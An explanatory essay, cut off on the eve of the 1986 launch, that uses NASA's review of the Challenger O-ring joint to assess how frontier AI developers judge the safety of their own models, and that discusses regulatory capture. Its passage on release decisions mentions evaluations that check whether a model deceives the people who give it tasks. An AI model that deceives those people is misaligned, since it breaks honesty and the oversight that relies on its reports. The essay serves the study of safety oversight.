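# The Challenger disaster as a model for judging AI developers that review their own safety

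## What is being compared, and the terms used

NASA, the United States space agency, operated the space shuttle and also certified before each flight that it was safe to launch. Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general AI models, are in a similar position. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and others largely test their own models, judge the results and decide on release themselves. Several writers on AI risk think NASA's record before the loss of the shuttle Challenger in January 1986 can help outsiders judge how far to trust a developer's review of its own models. The value of the comparison depends largely on the details, because a government agency with contractors and a private company with a product review their own safety in somewhat different ways. The comparison often comes with a charge of regulatory capture, a term with a narrower meaning than everyday use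 suggests.

### The shuttle programme and its levels

On 28 January 1986, in cold weather, rubber O-rings failed to seal a field joint (the seam between two segments) in Challenger's right-hand solid rocket booster. Amy Shira Teitel recounts that smoke escaped first, then flame. The shuttle broke apart about 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

Most of what the public knows about how NASA came to launch Challenger on the morning of January 28, 1986 comes from the *Report to the President* (1986) by the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident. President Reagan appointed commission members who had no connection with the mission, and they took much of their testimony in public hearings.

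The shuttle had three main elements: a winged orbiter that carried the crew, an external tank of liquid propellant, and two solid rocket boosters that ships recovered from the sea for reuse. NASA chose this design in 1972, largely because of its price. It had first wanted a fully reusable two-stage craft, but Congress and the White House budget office disliked the estimated development cost of $10–13 billion. NASA estimated that the cheaper version would cost $6.2 billion. The agency had not used solid-fuel boosters on crewed flights before, and chose them because they looked cheaper to develop, although liquid-fuel rockets might have cost less to operate. After four test flights in 1981 and 1982, NASA declared the shuttle "operational", a word the commission thought misleading because it suggested the routine of an airline. Challenger's last mission, 51-L, was the programme's 25th flight.

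Three NASA field centres shared the management of the shuttle. Johnson Space Center in Houston managed the orbiter. Marshall Space Flight Center in Huntsville, Alabama, managed the main engines, the tank and the boosters. Kennedy Space Center in Florida assembled, checked and launched the shuttle. Private contractors designed and built the hardware. Morton Thiokol, whose engineers worked in Utah, supplied the boosters. The shuttle programme had four levels of authority.

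| Level | Who held it in January 1986 | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| I | Jesse Moore, associate administrator for space flight, NASA headquarters | Policy, budgets and top-level technical matters |
| II | Arnold Aldrich, shuttle programme manager, Johnson | Programme requirements, and technical oversight on behalf of Level I |
| III | Project managers at Johnson and Marshall, among them Lawrence Mulloy for the boosters | Development, testing and delivery of hardware to the launch site |
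| IV | The contractors, including Morton Thiokol | Design and production |

A second, "institutional" chain ran through the directors of the centres. William Lucas, the director of Marshall, testified that Stanley Reinartz, who managed Marshall's shuttle projects office, reported on the programme to Aldrich in Houston and only kept Lucas informed. A manager at Marshall could therefore tell his centre's director about a problem without telling anyone in the first chain, which decided on launches.

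Before every launch, certification passed up through the levels of management in a series of meetings called the flight readiness review. The contractors first certified in writing that their hardware was ready. Level III managers received those certificates, and at Marshall there was then a presentation to the centre director. Each part of the programme then confirmed to Level II that it was ready, and the process ended about two weeks before launch with a conference led by the associate administrator. A Mission Management Team took over 48 hours before launch and met the day before launch to close out unfinished work and discuss new anomalies and the weather.

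Formally, serious concerns could reach NASA's top managers. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident noted that, until 1983, Level III had to report every problem with flight-critical hardware to Level II. It also found that although NASA had followed the review procedure for Challenger, the people who approved the launch did not know the recent history of the O-rings.

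Everyone in this chain worked for NASA or one of its contractors. They were insider reviewers, people who judge an organisation's safety while employed by, paid by or reporting to it.

### How a frontier developer decides on a release

AI developers review the safety of their models in much the same way, though the details differ. The review starts with safety evaluations, which test what dangerous things a model can do or tends to do. Testers may check whether the model can help a novice make a biological weapon, can break into a computer network, or deceives the people who give it tasks. Most testers are the developer's own staff. Sometimes the developer also invites an outside evaluator, a separate organization that tests models or audits developers.

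Staff then compare the results with the thresholds in the developer's safety framework, a set of rules that the company has written and published. Examples are OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. A threshold typically describes a level of capability. If a model reaches it, the framework requires a response, such as better protection of the model against theft, filters on certain requests, or no release until such safeguards exist. Test scores alone seldom show whether a model has reached a threshold, so somebody has to judge. A model may do well on a stand-in task, for example, while nobody knows how much it would help a real attacker.

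An internal review group usually makes a recommendation on that point, and senior executives decide. When the model comes out, the developer publishes a system card, a report on the tests and their results. Most outsiders therefore learn about the review after it is over, from the company that carried it out.

Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) object in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* that the organisations that define, conduct and enforce these policies are the ones whose releases the policies should constrain. That describes the structure fairly, but it does not establish whether the reviewers do the work badly. If anything, the AI case looks worse than NASA's in one respect, because the people who build an AI system and the people who judge it usually work for the same company, whereas Morton Thiokol built the booster and NASA officials accepted it.

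### Regulatory capture in the strict sense

Regulatory capture means that a regulator comes to serve the interests of those it regulates instead of the public. The idea owes much of its standing to the Chicago economist George Stigler, who argued in his 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation* that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. Firms can profit from the state's power to coerce by obtaining subsidies, keeping newcomers out, hampering substitute products or fixing prices. Stigler's examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not allowed any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", though almost every serious discussion of capture since has cited it.

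Stigler's evidence also shows how easily one can see capture where there may be none. In the early 1930s American states set weight limits on trucks, and Stigler found looser limits in states where the average railway haul was longer. He took this as a sign of railway influence, since trucks competed with trains mainly over short distances and the railways would have fought hardest for strict limits where hauls were short. Carrigan and Coglianese offer another explanation. Thinly populated states need long railway hauls, and heavy trucks endanger fewer people on their roads, so legislators serving the public could have produced the same correlation.

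A stricter definition came from Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*. On their account capture occurs when a regulated industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. This can happen in the writing of a law or in its application. Anyone who alleges it should show:

1. a model of the public interest that evidence or argument could overturn;
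2. a shift in policy away from that interest and towards the industry's;
3. action and intent by the industry, effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of the shift.

Most allegations fail on the last of these. A rule can suit an industry because officials made a mistake, because an agency drifted, or because the rule is good for both the public and the industry. A motive is not enough either. Carpenter and Moss discuss an 1892 letter in which the corporate lawyer Richard Olney advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, an early federal regulator. Olney expected the commission to adopt the railways' view as it aged. Later writers repeatedly quoted the letter as evidence of capture, but it is evidence only that one possibly interested observer predicted capture. Carpenter and Moss accept that their test may miss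 real cases, but they think false diagnoses are currently far more common.

Harm to the public interest is also hard to show. Engstrom (2013) observes that a claim of capture always rests on a difficult counterfactual, since it requires an idea of what the public interest was. Carpenter has suggested in ProMarket, an online publication, that one could look for the public interest in statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. This works tolerably well for an agency with a clear legal duty, but less well where legislators have not yet decided how much risk they will accept.

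Capture can also vary in degree. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation. They call it strong when the public would be better off if the regulation were scrapped or entirely replaced. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms get rules or enforcement loosened, whereas Stigler had worried mostly about firms using rules to shut out competitors. James Kwak, a contributor to their book, adds "cultural" capture, in which regulators absorb the industry's assumptions and vocabulary, perhaps without noticing. Carpenter and Moss would count this as capture only if the firms had set out to bring it about at the public's expense. Corrosive and cultural capture are the more likely forms when the complaint is that safety rules are too lax.

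### Self-regulation, delegation and dependence

In self-regulation, an organisation or industry sets and checks its own safety rules, so there is no regulator to capture. A frontier developer that tests a model under its own safety framework is regulating itself. If the framework is lax, the cause may be self-interest or error. Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture covers legislatures as well as agencies, so capture could still have occurred earlier, for instance if developers had deliberately talked legislators out of a law the public needed. Showing that would require separate evidence.

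In delegation, a regulator with real authority hands part of the checking to the firm it regulates. Barkett and colleagues give the example of the Boeing 737 MAX, an airliner model that had two crashes, in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees, acting as authorised representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), did much of the safety analysis and certification work that the FAA nominally oversaw. Barkett and colleagues see the same self-certification in frontier AI. In both cases the maker checks its own product, but the Boeing employees were using the FAA's authority, while a developer applying its own framework acts only on its own. Delegation is not in itself a sign of capture, because a regulator may delegate openly and for a sensible reason, such as the firm's better knowledge of the product.

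A regulator can also make every decision itself and still depend on the firm for information, as NASA's managers depended on Morton Thiokol's analyses of the booster. For AI, Barkett and colleagues argue that the expertise needed to evaluate frontier systems comes from building them, so the gap between developers and outside bodies widens with each year of progress. Officials may then decide in the firm's favour only because they have no other evidence, without anyone intending it. In that case, the remedy would be independent testing capacity, and rules against lobbying would do little good.

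NASA does not fit neatly into any of these categories. It was Morton Thiokol's customer and overseer, and it also flew the shuttle itself, so applying "capture" to it requires a good deal of argument.

### Who has made the comparison, and what to test

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) opened the discussion of organisational risks in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* with Challenger. They used the accident to argue that catastrophes happen even when competition is weak, since the space race with the Soviet Union had largely faded by 1986. In *Unsafe at any AUC* (AUC is a common score for a model's performance), Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) placed Challenger among disasters such as Chernobyl and Bhopal. They argue that safety is a property of the whole system of people, organisations and technology, and that good test results for a model cannot establish it. Although both papers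 draw on Challenger, Kroll and colleagues reject the concern with existential risk from future AI that Hendrycks and colleagues take seriously.

Barkett and colleagues draw the most direct parallel by applying the sociologist Diane Vaughan's idea of the normalization of deviance to AI companies themselves. Normalization of deviance is the gradual acceptance of a departure from standards because nothing has yet gone wrong. Barkett and colleagues concede that the present evidence is consistent with such a drift but does not prove it.

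Hendrycks and colleagues treat Challenger as a disaster that happened under little outside pressure. But Barkett and colleagues emphasize that the launch schedule had already slipped several times, and argue that this shifted the burden of proof onto the people urging caution. Both may be right, since an agency without a serious rival can still be running late. So evidence that AI companies compete does not by itself show that they are under the kind of pressure NASA was under.

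The comparison rests on three features of the NASA case: insider reviewers, schedule pressure and suppressed dissent. AI developers plainly have insider reviewers, so the open questions are whether the reviewers' position affected their conclusions and whether anyone independent could have corrected them. A deadline alone is weak evidence of schedule pressure, because every project has deadlines. Stronger evidence would show that a date shortened a test or changed what the reviewers asked for before approving. Evidence of suppressed dissent has to show whether the decision-makers heard an objection and overruled it, or whether it never reached them.

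## The O-ring joint: how a known flaw passed every review, 1977–1985

Engineers at Marshall and at Morton Thiokol had known of a weakness in the field joint for more than eight years when NASA launched Challenger. They measured it, argued about it and recorded it in official documents, and the shuttle kept flying. One review after another passed the joint even though little of this was secret inside the booster project.

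### A joint that opened when it should have closed

Each booster held its fuel in steel cases stacked end to end. Where two cases met, a tongue of metal around the edge of one (the tang) fitted into a groove in the other (the clevis), and two rubber O-rings closed the gap between them. Workers packed the inner side of the joint with putty to keep hot gas off the rubber. At ignition the gas would push the putty towards the O-rings, compressing the air in front of it, and the air would force the first, or primary, O-ring into the gap and seal it. If the primary O-ring failed, the secondary would seal the joint in the same way.

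Thiokol borrowed the joint's layout from the Air Force's Titan III, one of the most reliable solid rockets ever built, but changed it. On the Titan, the insulation of neighbouring cases fitted tightly together, so the single O-ring could take the full gas pressure but seldom needed to. Thiokol's O-rings took that pressure with only putty in front of them. The tang was also longer, to make room for the second O-ring, and bent more easily. NASA's evaluation board had ranked Thiokol last of four bidders on design. The officials who chose the company in 1973 thought that the technical faults were easy to correct and that the price advantage was large, and they particularly praised the double O-ring.

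In 1977 Thiokol tested the strength of a case by filling it with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The case held, but instruments at the joint recorded the tang and clevis bending apart, where Thiokol's analysis had predicted that they would press together. The gap at the primary O-ring opened by as much as 0.052 inches (1.3 mm). This movement, which engineers called joint rotation, reduced the squeeze on the rubber in the first milliseconds after ignition. It could also pull the metal away altogether from the secondary O-ring, the joint's backup.

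Marshall's engineers took joint rotation more seriously than Thiokol did. Thiokol reported the result but doubted that the rotation would cause significant trouble, and it scheduled no further tests of it. In October 1977 Leon Ray, an engineer at Marshall, wrote that leaving the design alone was "unacceptable" and recommended a new tang as the best long-term fix. He then wrote two memos that his branch chief, John Miller, signed. The first, in January 1978, said that a proper seal was "mandatory to prevent hot gas leaks and resulting catastrophic failure", and the second, in January 1979, called Thiokol's position "completely unacceptable". In February 1979 Ray took the measurements to two makers of O-rings, and staff at one of them told him that the gap was larger than any they had seen.

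The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found no reply to Miller from the chief engineer who received both memos, and Thiokol apparently never got copies. A copy of the second memo did go to George Hardy, who managed the booster project at Marshall at the time. The objection therefore reached someone with authority over the booster, but the design did not change.

The joint came under review again in 1980, when a NASA committee examined whether the whole shuttle was fit to fly. Its propulsion panel noticed that the standard leak check pushed the primary O-ring in the wrong direction, so the ring had to cross its groove at ignition before it could seal. The panel asked for full-scale motor firings at a range of temperatures and for a burst test with one O-ring removed. NASA's booster managers answered that existing tests met the intent of these requests, and that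 larger O-rings and thicker shims (metal strips that tighten the fit) had made the safety factors adequate. The panel declared the motor's certification satisfactory that September.

### Criticality 1, the waiver and the old label

NASA rated every shuttle component by what its failure would do. Criticality 1 meant the loss of the vehicle or crew, with no backup. Criticality 1R meant the same loss, but only if a second, redundant component also failed. In November 1980 NASA listed the field joint as 1R. In the same entry, it acknowledged that joint rotation loosened the secondary O-ring once the motor reached about 40 per cent of its maximum pressure, and that nobody knew whether that ring would then seal if the primary O-ring failed. Arnold Aldrich, the shuttle programme manager in 1986, told investigators that he would call an item with that description Criticality 1.

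After more pressure tests in May 1982, Marshall's managers accepted what Ray had concluded years earlier, and in December they changed the joint's rating to Criticality 1. NASA required shuttle subsystems to be fail-safe, meaning that a mission could still end safely after one failure. With the new rating, the joint no longer met that requirement because it had only one dependable O-ring, so the programme needed a waiver. Michael Weeks, a senior official at headquarters, signed it on 28 March 1983, and the sixth mission, STS-6, took off on 4 April. Aldrich and a colleague at Johnson said that NASA approved the waiver so that STS-6 could fly. Weeks denied any connection and said that people in the programme thought of the booster as "probably one of the least worrisome things" they had.

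Thiokol, the contractor whose design had failed the rule, supplied the argument for waiving it. Howard McIntosh, a Thiokol engineer, justified keeping a joint with a single working seal by citing the Titan's record and the company's own tests. He also argued that the joint had moved too little in a recent test to unseat the secondary O-ring, and so came close to claiming that the backup worked after all. McIntosh later admitted that he had hoped the data would restore the 1R rating.

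NASA's managers needed little persuading. Hardy and Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project from late 1982, believed that the secondary O-ring would fail only in joints where every part was at the unfavourable end of its permitted size range. Glynn Lunney, then the Level II manager, approved the waiver on the same understanding, though the waiver contained no such qualification. Ray and Miller still disputed Thiokol's measurements, and the two sides eventually agreed on a "referee" test, which was unfinished when Challenger was lost.

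Meanwhile, staff at Thiokol and Marshall kept writing 1R on their problem reports. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found the old label in Marshall's tracking system on 7 March 1986, more than five weeks after the accident. Wiley Bunn, Marshall's director of reliability and quality assurance, called this "a sheer quality escape", NASA jargon for a failure to catch an avoidable problem. Any manager who relied on those reports would have believed the joint had a backup that NASA no longer officially counted on.

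### The flight record

Hot gas first damaged an O-ring in flight on the second shuttle mission, STS-2, in November 1981. It eroded a primary O-ring in a field joint to a depth of 0.053 inches, the deepest erosion found in a field joint before Challenger's last flight. Nobody raised the damage in the readiness reviews for the next mission, and Marshall did not enter it in its problem-tracking system. Inspectors found no other field-joint damage from the first nine flights, but they could not examine the boosters from the fourth, which NASA had lost at sea.

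O-ring damage became common starting with the tenth flight, in February 1984, which NASA called 41-B under a new numbering system (4 for the fiscal year, 1 for the launch site, B for the second mission scheduled). The commission's flight-by-flight list shows trouble in the field joints on six of the 15 flights from the tenth to the twenty-fourth, and on one of those six the O-ring was only heated. Adding Challenger makes seven of 16. Yet the commission wrote that more than half of the missions from the tenth to the twenty-fifth had erosion or blow-by, which is hot gas leaking past an O-ring, in a field joint. "More than half" is right only if one also counts the nozzle joints, which had a similar pair of O-rings where the nozzle meets the motor. With those included, 12 of the 15 flights before Challenger had some damage or heating.

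A safety check probably contributed to the O-ring damage. Before each launch, technicians checked for leaks by pumping air between the two O-rings. At low pressure the putty could hold the air by itself and hide a bad O-ring, so NASA raised the pressure in steps from 50 to 200 pounds per square inch (psi). The higher pressure made holes in the putty, and at ignition these holes directed jets of hot gas onto the rubber. For nozzle joints, the share of flights with damage or heating rose from 12 per cent to 56 per cent after the first increase, and to 88 per cent after the second. Other things had also changed, including the brand of putty and the reuse of cases. But Mulloy agreed in testimony that the leak check could cause the erosion and that this had concerned him. He and Thiokol kept the check because they wanted to be sure the primary O-ring could seal.

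### What each level of review received

In each flight readiness review, a series of boards at Marshall examined the boosters and took one agreed position to Levels II and I. *Flight Readiness Review Treatment of O-ring Problems*, an appendix to the Rogers Commission's 1986 report, lists what each board heard. The fullest example is the review for mission 51-E in early 1985. That review followed mission 51-C, the coldest launch until then. On 51-C, hot gas got past two primary O-rings in field joints and, for the first time, heated a secondary O-ring.

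| Date in 1985 | Who met | What they heard about the O-rings |
|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Marshall's motor managers, with Thiokol | A first description of the field-joint damage, a summary of earlier damage and a prediction of the worst erosion to expect |
| 8 February | Marshall's booster board, under Mulloy | Thiokol's most detailed analysis so far, including a warning that cold made blow-by more likely |
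| 12 February | Marshall's shuttle projects board | A slightly shorter version, with the warning about cold; the O-ring items marked "closed" |
| 14 February | Marshall's centre board | No detailed treatment |
| 21 February | Level I, headquarters | Two charts, with no mention of cold, that called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" |

Mulloy had asked for the full history in an urgent message on 31 January, so he was hardly trying to hide the subject. But headquarters received only the conclusion of the analysis, which depended on a redundancy that NASA had formally stopped claiming two years earlier.

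In the reviews for Challenger's launch, the upper levels received nothing about the O-rings. Thiokol's certification of 9 January 1986 did not mention them, and neither did the endorsement that Mulloy co-signed six days later. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident searched several inches of paper from those reviews and found no reference to them.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan, in *Rational Choice, Situated Action, and the Social Control of Organizations*, explains the loss of detail without assuming that anyone hid anything. The shuttle had 60 million parts, and the people at the top of the chain had more documents than they could read, so they relied on briefings. Reviewers questioned the presenters aggressively, but they could only challenge what the presenters showed them, and the booster engineers always brought numbers. Vaughan calls this "structural secrecy"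 and thinks all large organisations suffer from it. If that is right, more levels of review would not have helped much, because every level got its facts from the same small group.

The pace of launches made the problem worse. Marshall's booster board met to review mission 51-B four days before the preceding mission, 51-D, had launched. The commission found no readiness review that covered the damage to 51-D's nozzle joints or to those of 51-G, two flights later.

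### The launch constraint

Mission 51-E never flew because of trouble with its payload, and NASA used the hardware for 51-B in April 1985. The February review had projected that a primary O-ring in a nozzle joint would lose at most 0.070 inches and a secondary at most 0.004. On 25 June, staff at Thiokol's plant took apart the left nozzle joint from 51-B. The primary O-ring had lost 0.171 inches, almost two and a half times the projected maximum, and the secondary had lost 0.032 inches, eight times the maximum. The primary had apparently never sealed, and the secondary alone had held back the gas.

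Mulloy and Marshall's problem assessment committee responded by imposing a launch constraint. Under Marshall's rules, a constraint blocked launches until engineers had resolved the problem with critical hardware or could give sufficient reason to think it would not occur on the next flight. Mulloy understood it more loosely, as a duty to discuss the problem at each readiness review and show that the latest damage was within past experience. He could waive the constraint as well as impose it, and he waived it for six flights in a row.

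The constraint covered only the nozzle joint. Sally Ride, an astronaut who sat on the commission, argued to Mulloy that if the erosion analysis had failed so badly for the nozzle, the similar analysis for the field joint must be suspect too. He answered that the nozzle's O-ring had probably never been able to seal, and that a leak check at 100 psi had missed the fault. The field joints were already checked at 200 psi. His answer was coherent, but the higher pressure he relied on to catch such faults was also making holes in the putty.

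NASA required project offices to report launch constraints to Level II, but Marshall did not. Neither Aldrich nor Jesse Moore, the head of space flight at headquarters, knew about the constraint, the reason for it or the six waivers. Thiokol's witnesses said they had not known about the constraint either, although the company's letters cited the record that contained it.

Headquarters did get one full warning by another route, a briefing on 19 August 1985 at which managers from Marshall and Thiokol presented every known case of O-ring erosion. They called the lack of a good secondary seal in the field joint "most critical" and asked for faster work on a remedy, but also concluded that it was safe to keep flying. The commission thought the briefing was detailed enough to require corrective action before the next launch.

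By then the strongest objections came from inside Thiokol. In July Roger Boisjoly, a structures engineer, warned the company's vice president of engineering in writing that a similar failure in a field joint could kill a crew. Thiokol set up a task force in August. In October Robert Ebeling, who managed the motor's ignition system, began a report on the task force with the word "HELP!" and complained of constant delays. Ebeling had come to think Thiokol should ship no more motors until it had fixed the joint. He said so to colleagues on the task force but "unfortunately, not to the right people," as he later told the commission.

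In December 1985 Thiokol proposed closing the O-ring problems in Marshall's tracking system, although its task force had no solution yet. Brian Russell, who had drafted the request, testified that Marshall's director of engineering wanted old problems off the list. When the chairman asked why he had gone along, Russell replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy said that he rejected the request, but on 23 January 1986 somebody entered the problem as closed. Mulloy blamed that error when asked why the constraint was missing from Challenger's readiness review. His explanation fits the dates poorly, since headquarters had held its review on 15 January, eight days before that entry, though the system had shown a "contractor closure" since December.

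### Normalization of deviance

Vaughan's 1996 book *The Challenger Launch Decision* describes these years as a cycle that NASA repeated many times. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. The original design allowed for no erosion, so any damaged O-ring was a failure by that standard. Each review instead compared new damage with the last accepted result, which made it seem a little more of something NASA had already approved.

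The language of the briefings shows the drift. In March 1984, after 41-B, reviewers at Marshall first heard erosion called "acceptable". An analysis put the worst possible loss at 0.090 inches, and in a laboratory test an O-ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed at three times the motor's pressure. The two figures differed by about 5 per cent. In September 1984, after the first blow-by in flight, Mulloy spoke of "allowable" erosion. In July 1985 he gave a rationale for accepting erosion of a secondary O-ring as well. By that autumn the damage was "within experience base", and in December headquarters heard that mission 61-B had had no anomalies, although two of its O-rings had eroded.

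Some of this was ordinary learning, since new machines rarely behave exactly as their designers predict and engineers have to decide which deviations to accept. The laboratory test was real evidence. But nobody checked how far the accepted limit had moved from the original requirement, and nobody understood the erosion well enough to explain why it should stop where the analysis predicted.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, was scathing about that analysis in his appendix *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. The analysis fitted a curve to data, but some of the data points lay at twice the curve's value, so erosion twice as deep as predicted would have been unremarkable. Officials had also claimed a "safety factor of three" because erosion had gone only a third as deep as the cut that made an O-ring fail in a test. Feynman compared this with a new bridge whose beam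 cracks a third of the way through under its normal load. The bridge still stands, but it has no safety factor, because its designers did not expect the beam to crack at all.

He found the same drift in the main engines, which had a different contractor. NASA had started from an aviation rule that limited an engine to half the time that two sample engines had run without failing. After some turbine blades cracked, NASA set the limit at 1,375 seconds of full-power running, the point at which inspectors had found the earliest crack. It also counted only a broken blade as a failure. The drift in the engines makes it harder to blame Mulloy or Thiokol for the whole problem.

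Vaughan thinks the process seemed reasonable to the people inside it because the damage came irregularly. Engineers found a local cause for each case and fixed it, and the next flights came back without damage. As she points out in Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, they also had no readings from the O-rings during flight and learned what had happened only when the boosters returned. Her explanation fits the early years well, since only five of the first 14 flights had known damage or heating in any field or nozzle joint. It does not fit the next ten flights, which began in 1985, because nine of them had some. By then there was a pattern, but nobody had put the data together to show it. Bunn said afterwards that, had his staff assembled the data properly, it "just jumps off the page at you".

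Vaughan and the commission also disagree about blame. Vaughan concludes that the managers broke no rules and that the disaster was a mistake, not misconduct. The commission cites a rule about reporting launch constraints that Marshall broke. The commission has the better evidence on that point, but the rest of Vaughan's account does not depend on it. People can normalise a danger while following every procedure, and most decisions about the joint did go through the proper channels.

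### What 24 safe flights could prove

A common argument for accepting the O-ring damage was that the shuttle had flown with it before and come back. How much was that worth? Suppose that every flight has the same independent chance *p* of losing the shuttle. The chance of 24 safe flights in a row is then (1 − *p*)^24. The largest risk that such a run leaves plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, is the value of *p* that makes this equal to 0.05:

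*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) ≈ 0.12

The 24 successes ruled out little except risks above about 12 per cent per flight, or one loss in every eight or nine. If the true risk was 1 in 100, the shuttle had a 79 per cent chance (0.99^24) of surviving all 24 flights. If it was 1 in 100,000, survival was almost certain. The record therefore favoured the lower figure by only about 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence. To support 1 in 100,000 from successes alone, NASA would have needed about 300,000 flights without a loss. This calculation is crude because flights differed in temperature and leak-check pressure, but those differences make the record an even less reliable guide to the risk.

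Feynman found two estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle in use at NASA. Working engineers put it at roughly 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000, a rate at which NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. He also collected estimates for individual parts.

| Part | Source of the estimate | Chance of failure |
|---|---|---|
| One solid rocket | Range safety officer, from 121 failures in nearly 2,900 past rocket flights | 1 in 25 |
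| One solid rocket of a mature design | Feynman | 1 in 50, or just under 1 in 100 with special care |
| Main engines | NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |
| Main engines | Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| Main engines | Engineers at Marshall | 1 in 300 |
| Main engines | An independent engineer who advised NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |

Since the shuttle had two boosters, the failure rates for solid rockets must be doubled to give the risk per flight. Management replied that those rockets had carried no crew, and that on a crewed vehicle the probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman could not tell whether this meant that the probability was close to 1 or that it ought to be.

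Among the engineers, estimates of the risk of main engine failure rise with distance from the manufacturer, as one would expect if insider reviewers lean towards optimism. But these are three informal figures, and the most optimistic estimate came from NASA managers, who had not built the engines and whose own engineers at Marshall put the risk more than 300 times higher.

### Why near misses reassure people

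Counting only losses also ignores most of the evidence. Several of the 24 flights were near misses, and a careful observer would have raised the estimated risk after each one. Feynman made the point with Russian roulette, where surviving the first shot is little comfort for the next.

*How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008) argues that organisations learn from obvious failures but seldom from near misses, because managers count a near miss as a success and then feel safer. The paper distinguishes the risk a person feels from the risk a person could calculate. In one experiment, Dillon and Tinsley showed two groups the same data on failures and gave one group an extra paragraph about near misses. Everything else was equal, so that paragraph could explain a difference between the groups' decisions.

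In later work, which the security writer Bruce Schneier (2015) quoted in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, the same two researchers and Matthew Cronin found that the effect of a near miss depends largely on how people interpret it. Those who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risk. Such experiments cannot show what managers at Marshall were thinking, but mission 51-B could easily be read in two ways, because a primary O-ring had failed and a secondary O-ring had held. Mulloy later described the erosion of the secondary as something "we certainly did not understand", although he had presented the problem to headquarters as closed a week after the erosion was discovered.

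## The night before the launch: schedule pressure and the overruled engineers

In January 1986, the people responsible for the O-rings were also trying to meet the busiest launch schedule NASA had ever set. On the 27th, the day before Challenger flew, Thiokol's engineers asked them to wait for warmer weather, but Thiokol withdrew the request before midnight. NASA was clearly under pressure to launch, though it is harder to show that this pressure caused Thiokol's reversal.

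### A flight rate beyond NASA's means

NASA had promised Congress and its customers cheap, routine transport to orbit, and the shuttle could be cheap only if it flew often. An early plan called for one launch a week. In 1985 the target was 24 a year by 1990. NASA flew nine missions that year and scheduled 15 for 1986, a number the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident doubted it could have reached.

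NASA was short of spare parts. It had received 32,000 of the 50,000 items it needed to support 12 flights a year, and had cut $83.3 million from the $285.3 million that managers at Johnson wanted for orbiter logistics. To get Challenger ready, technicians took 45 of about 300 required parts from other orbiters, which risked damaging those orbiters as well as Challenger. Crew training was close to its limit, because the two simulators could prepare crews for only 12 to 15 flights a year. The astronaut Henry Hartsfield said somebody would soon have had to postpone a launch because the crew was not ready. Some contract staff at Kennedy worked 72 hours a week or more. On 6 January 1986, fatigue contributed to a serious loss of liquid oxygen less than five minutes before a planned launch.

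NASA added to the schedule pressure by rarely refusing a customer's request. When one satellite's owner asked for a later flight, NASA changed the cargo of four missions. It also added two members of Congress, Jake Garn and Bill Nelson, to crews at a late stage. The House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986) accepted that Congress and the administration had helped create the pressure, and concluded that the drive for 24 flights a year "directly contributed to unsafe launch operations".

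Most of this is evidence of overload. The clearest case of a deadline changing a safety decision is Centaur, a rocket stage with volatile propellants that NASA planned to carry in the orbiter's cargo bay. Two Centaurs were due to send probes towards Jupiter in May 1986, and missing that date meant waiting a year for the planets to line up again. NASA planned safety improvements for a later military version but, in the rush, did not approve them for the first two. After the accident, it allotted more than $75 million to make those improvements.

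The House Committee on Science and Technology found that NASA and Thiokol had recognised the problem with the booster joint early enough to redesign it, but put schedule and cost ahead of safety. They chose a 27-month programme of repairs and kept flying in the meantime.

Thiokol had its own reasons to keep NASA happy. Its booster contract was worth an estimated $800 million, and the House committee complained that NASA's contract incentives mostly rewarded meeting cost and schedule targets. In a memo of 22 July 1985, Roger Boisjoly predicted that NASA might give the motor contract to a competitor if Thiokol did not solve the seal problem in time. Fear of losing the contract gave Thiokol a reason to fix the joint quickly, but also a reason not to annoy NASA.

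The commission took sworn statements from everyone involved in the launch decision and found no evidence of pressure from outside NASA. Some press reports had blamed such pressure, and one rumour was that officials wanted the crew in orbit for a live link during President Reagan's State of the Union address. NASA had planned no such link, and it never scheduled a broadcast in the first 48 hours of a flight.

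### The forecast and the first call

NASA called off a launch attempt at 12:36 p.m. on 27 January because of crosswinds, and set the next one for 9:38 the following morning. Lawrence Wear, who managed the solid rocket motor at Marshall, was the first to raise the cold. At about 1 p.m. he asked a Thiokol manager whether the company had any concerns, given what it had said after the cold launch of 51-C a year earlier. The question soon reached Robert Ebeling in Utah, who called in Boisjoly and several other engineers. They agreed that the forecast cold would take the joint far below any temperature they had data for.

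Ebeling called Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at Kennedy. McDonald obtained the latest forecast, a low of 22°F (−6°C) before dawn and 26°F at launch time. He told Ebeling to involve Robert Lund, the vice president of engineering, because he wanted "an engineering decision, not a program management decision".

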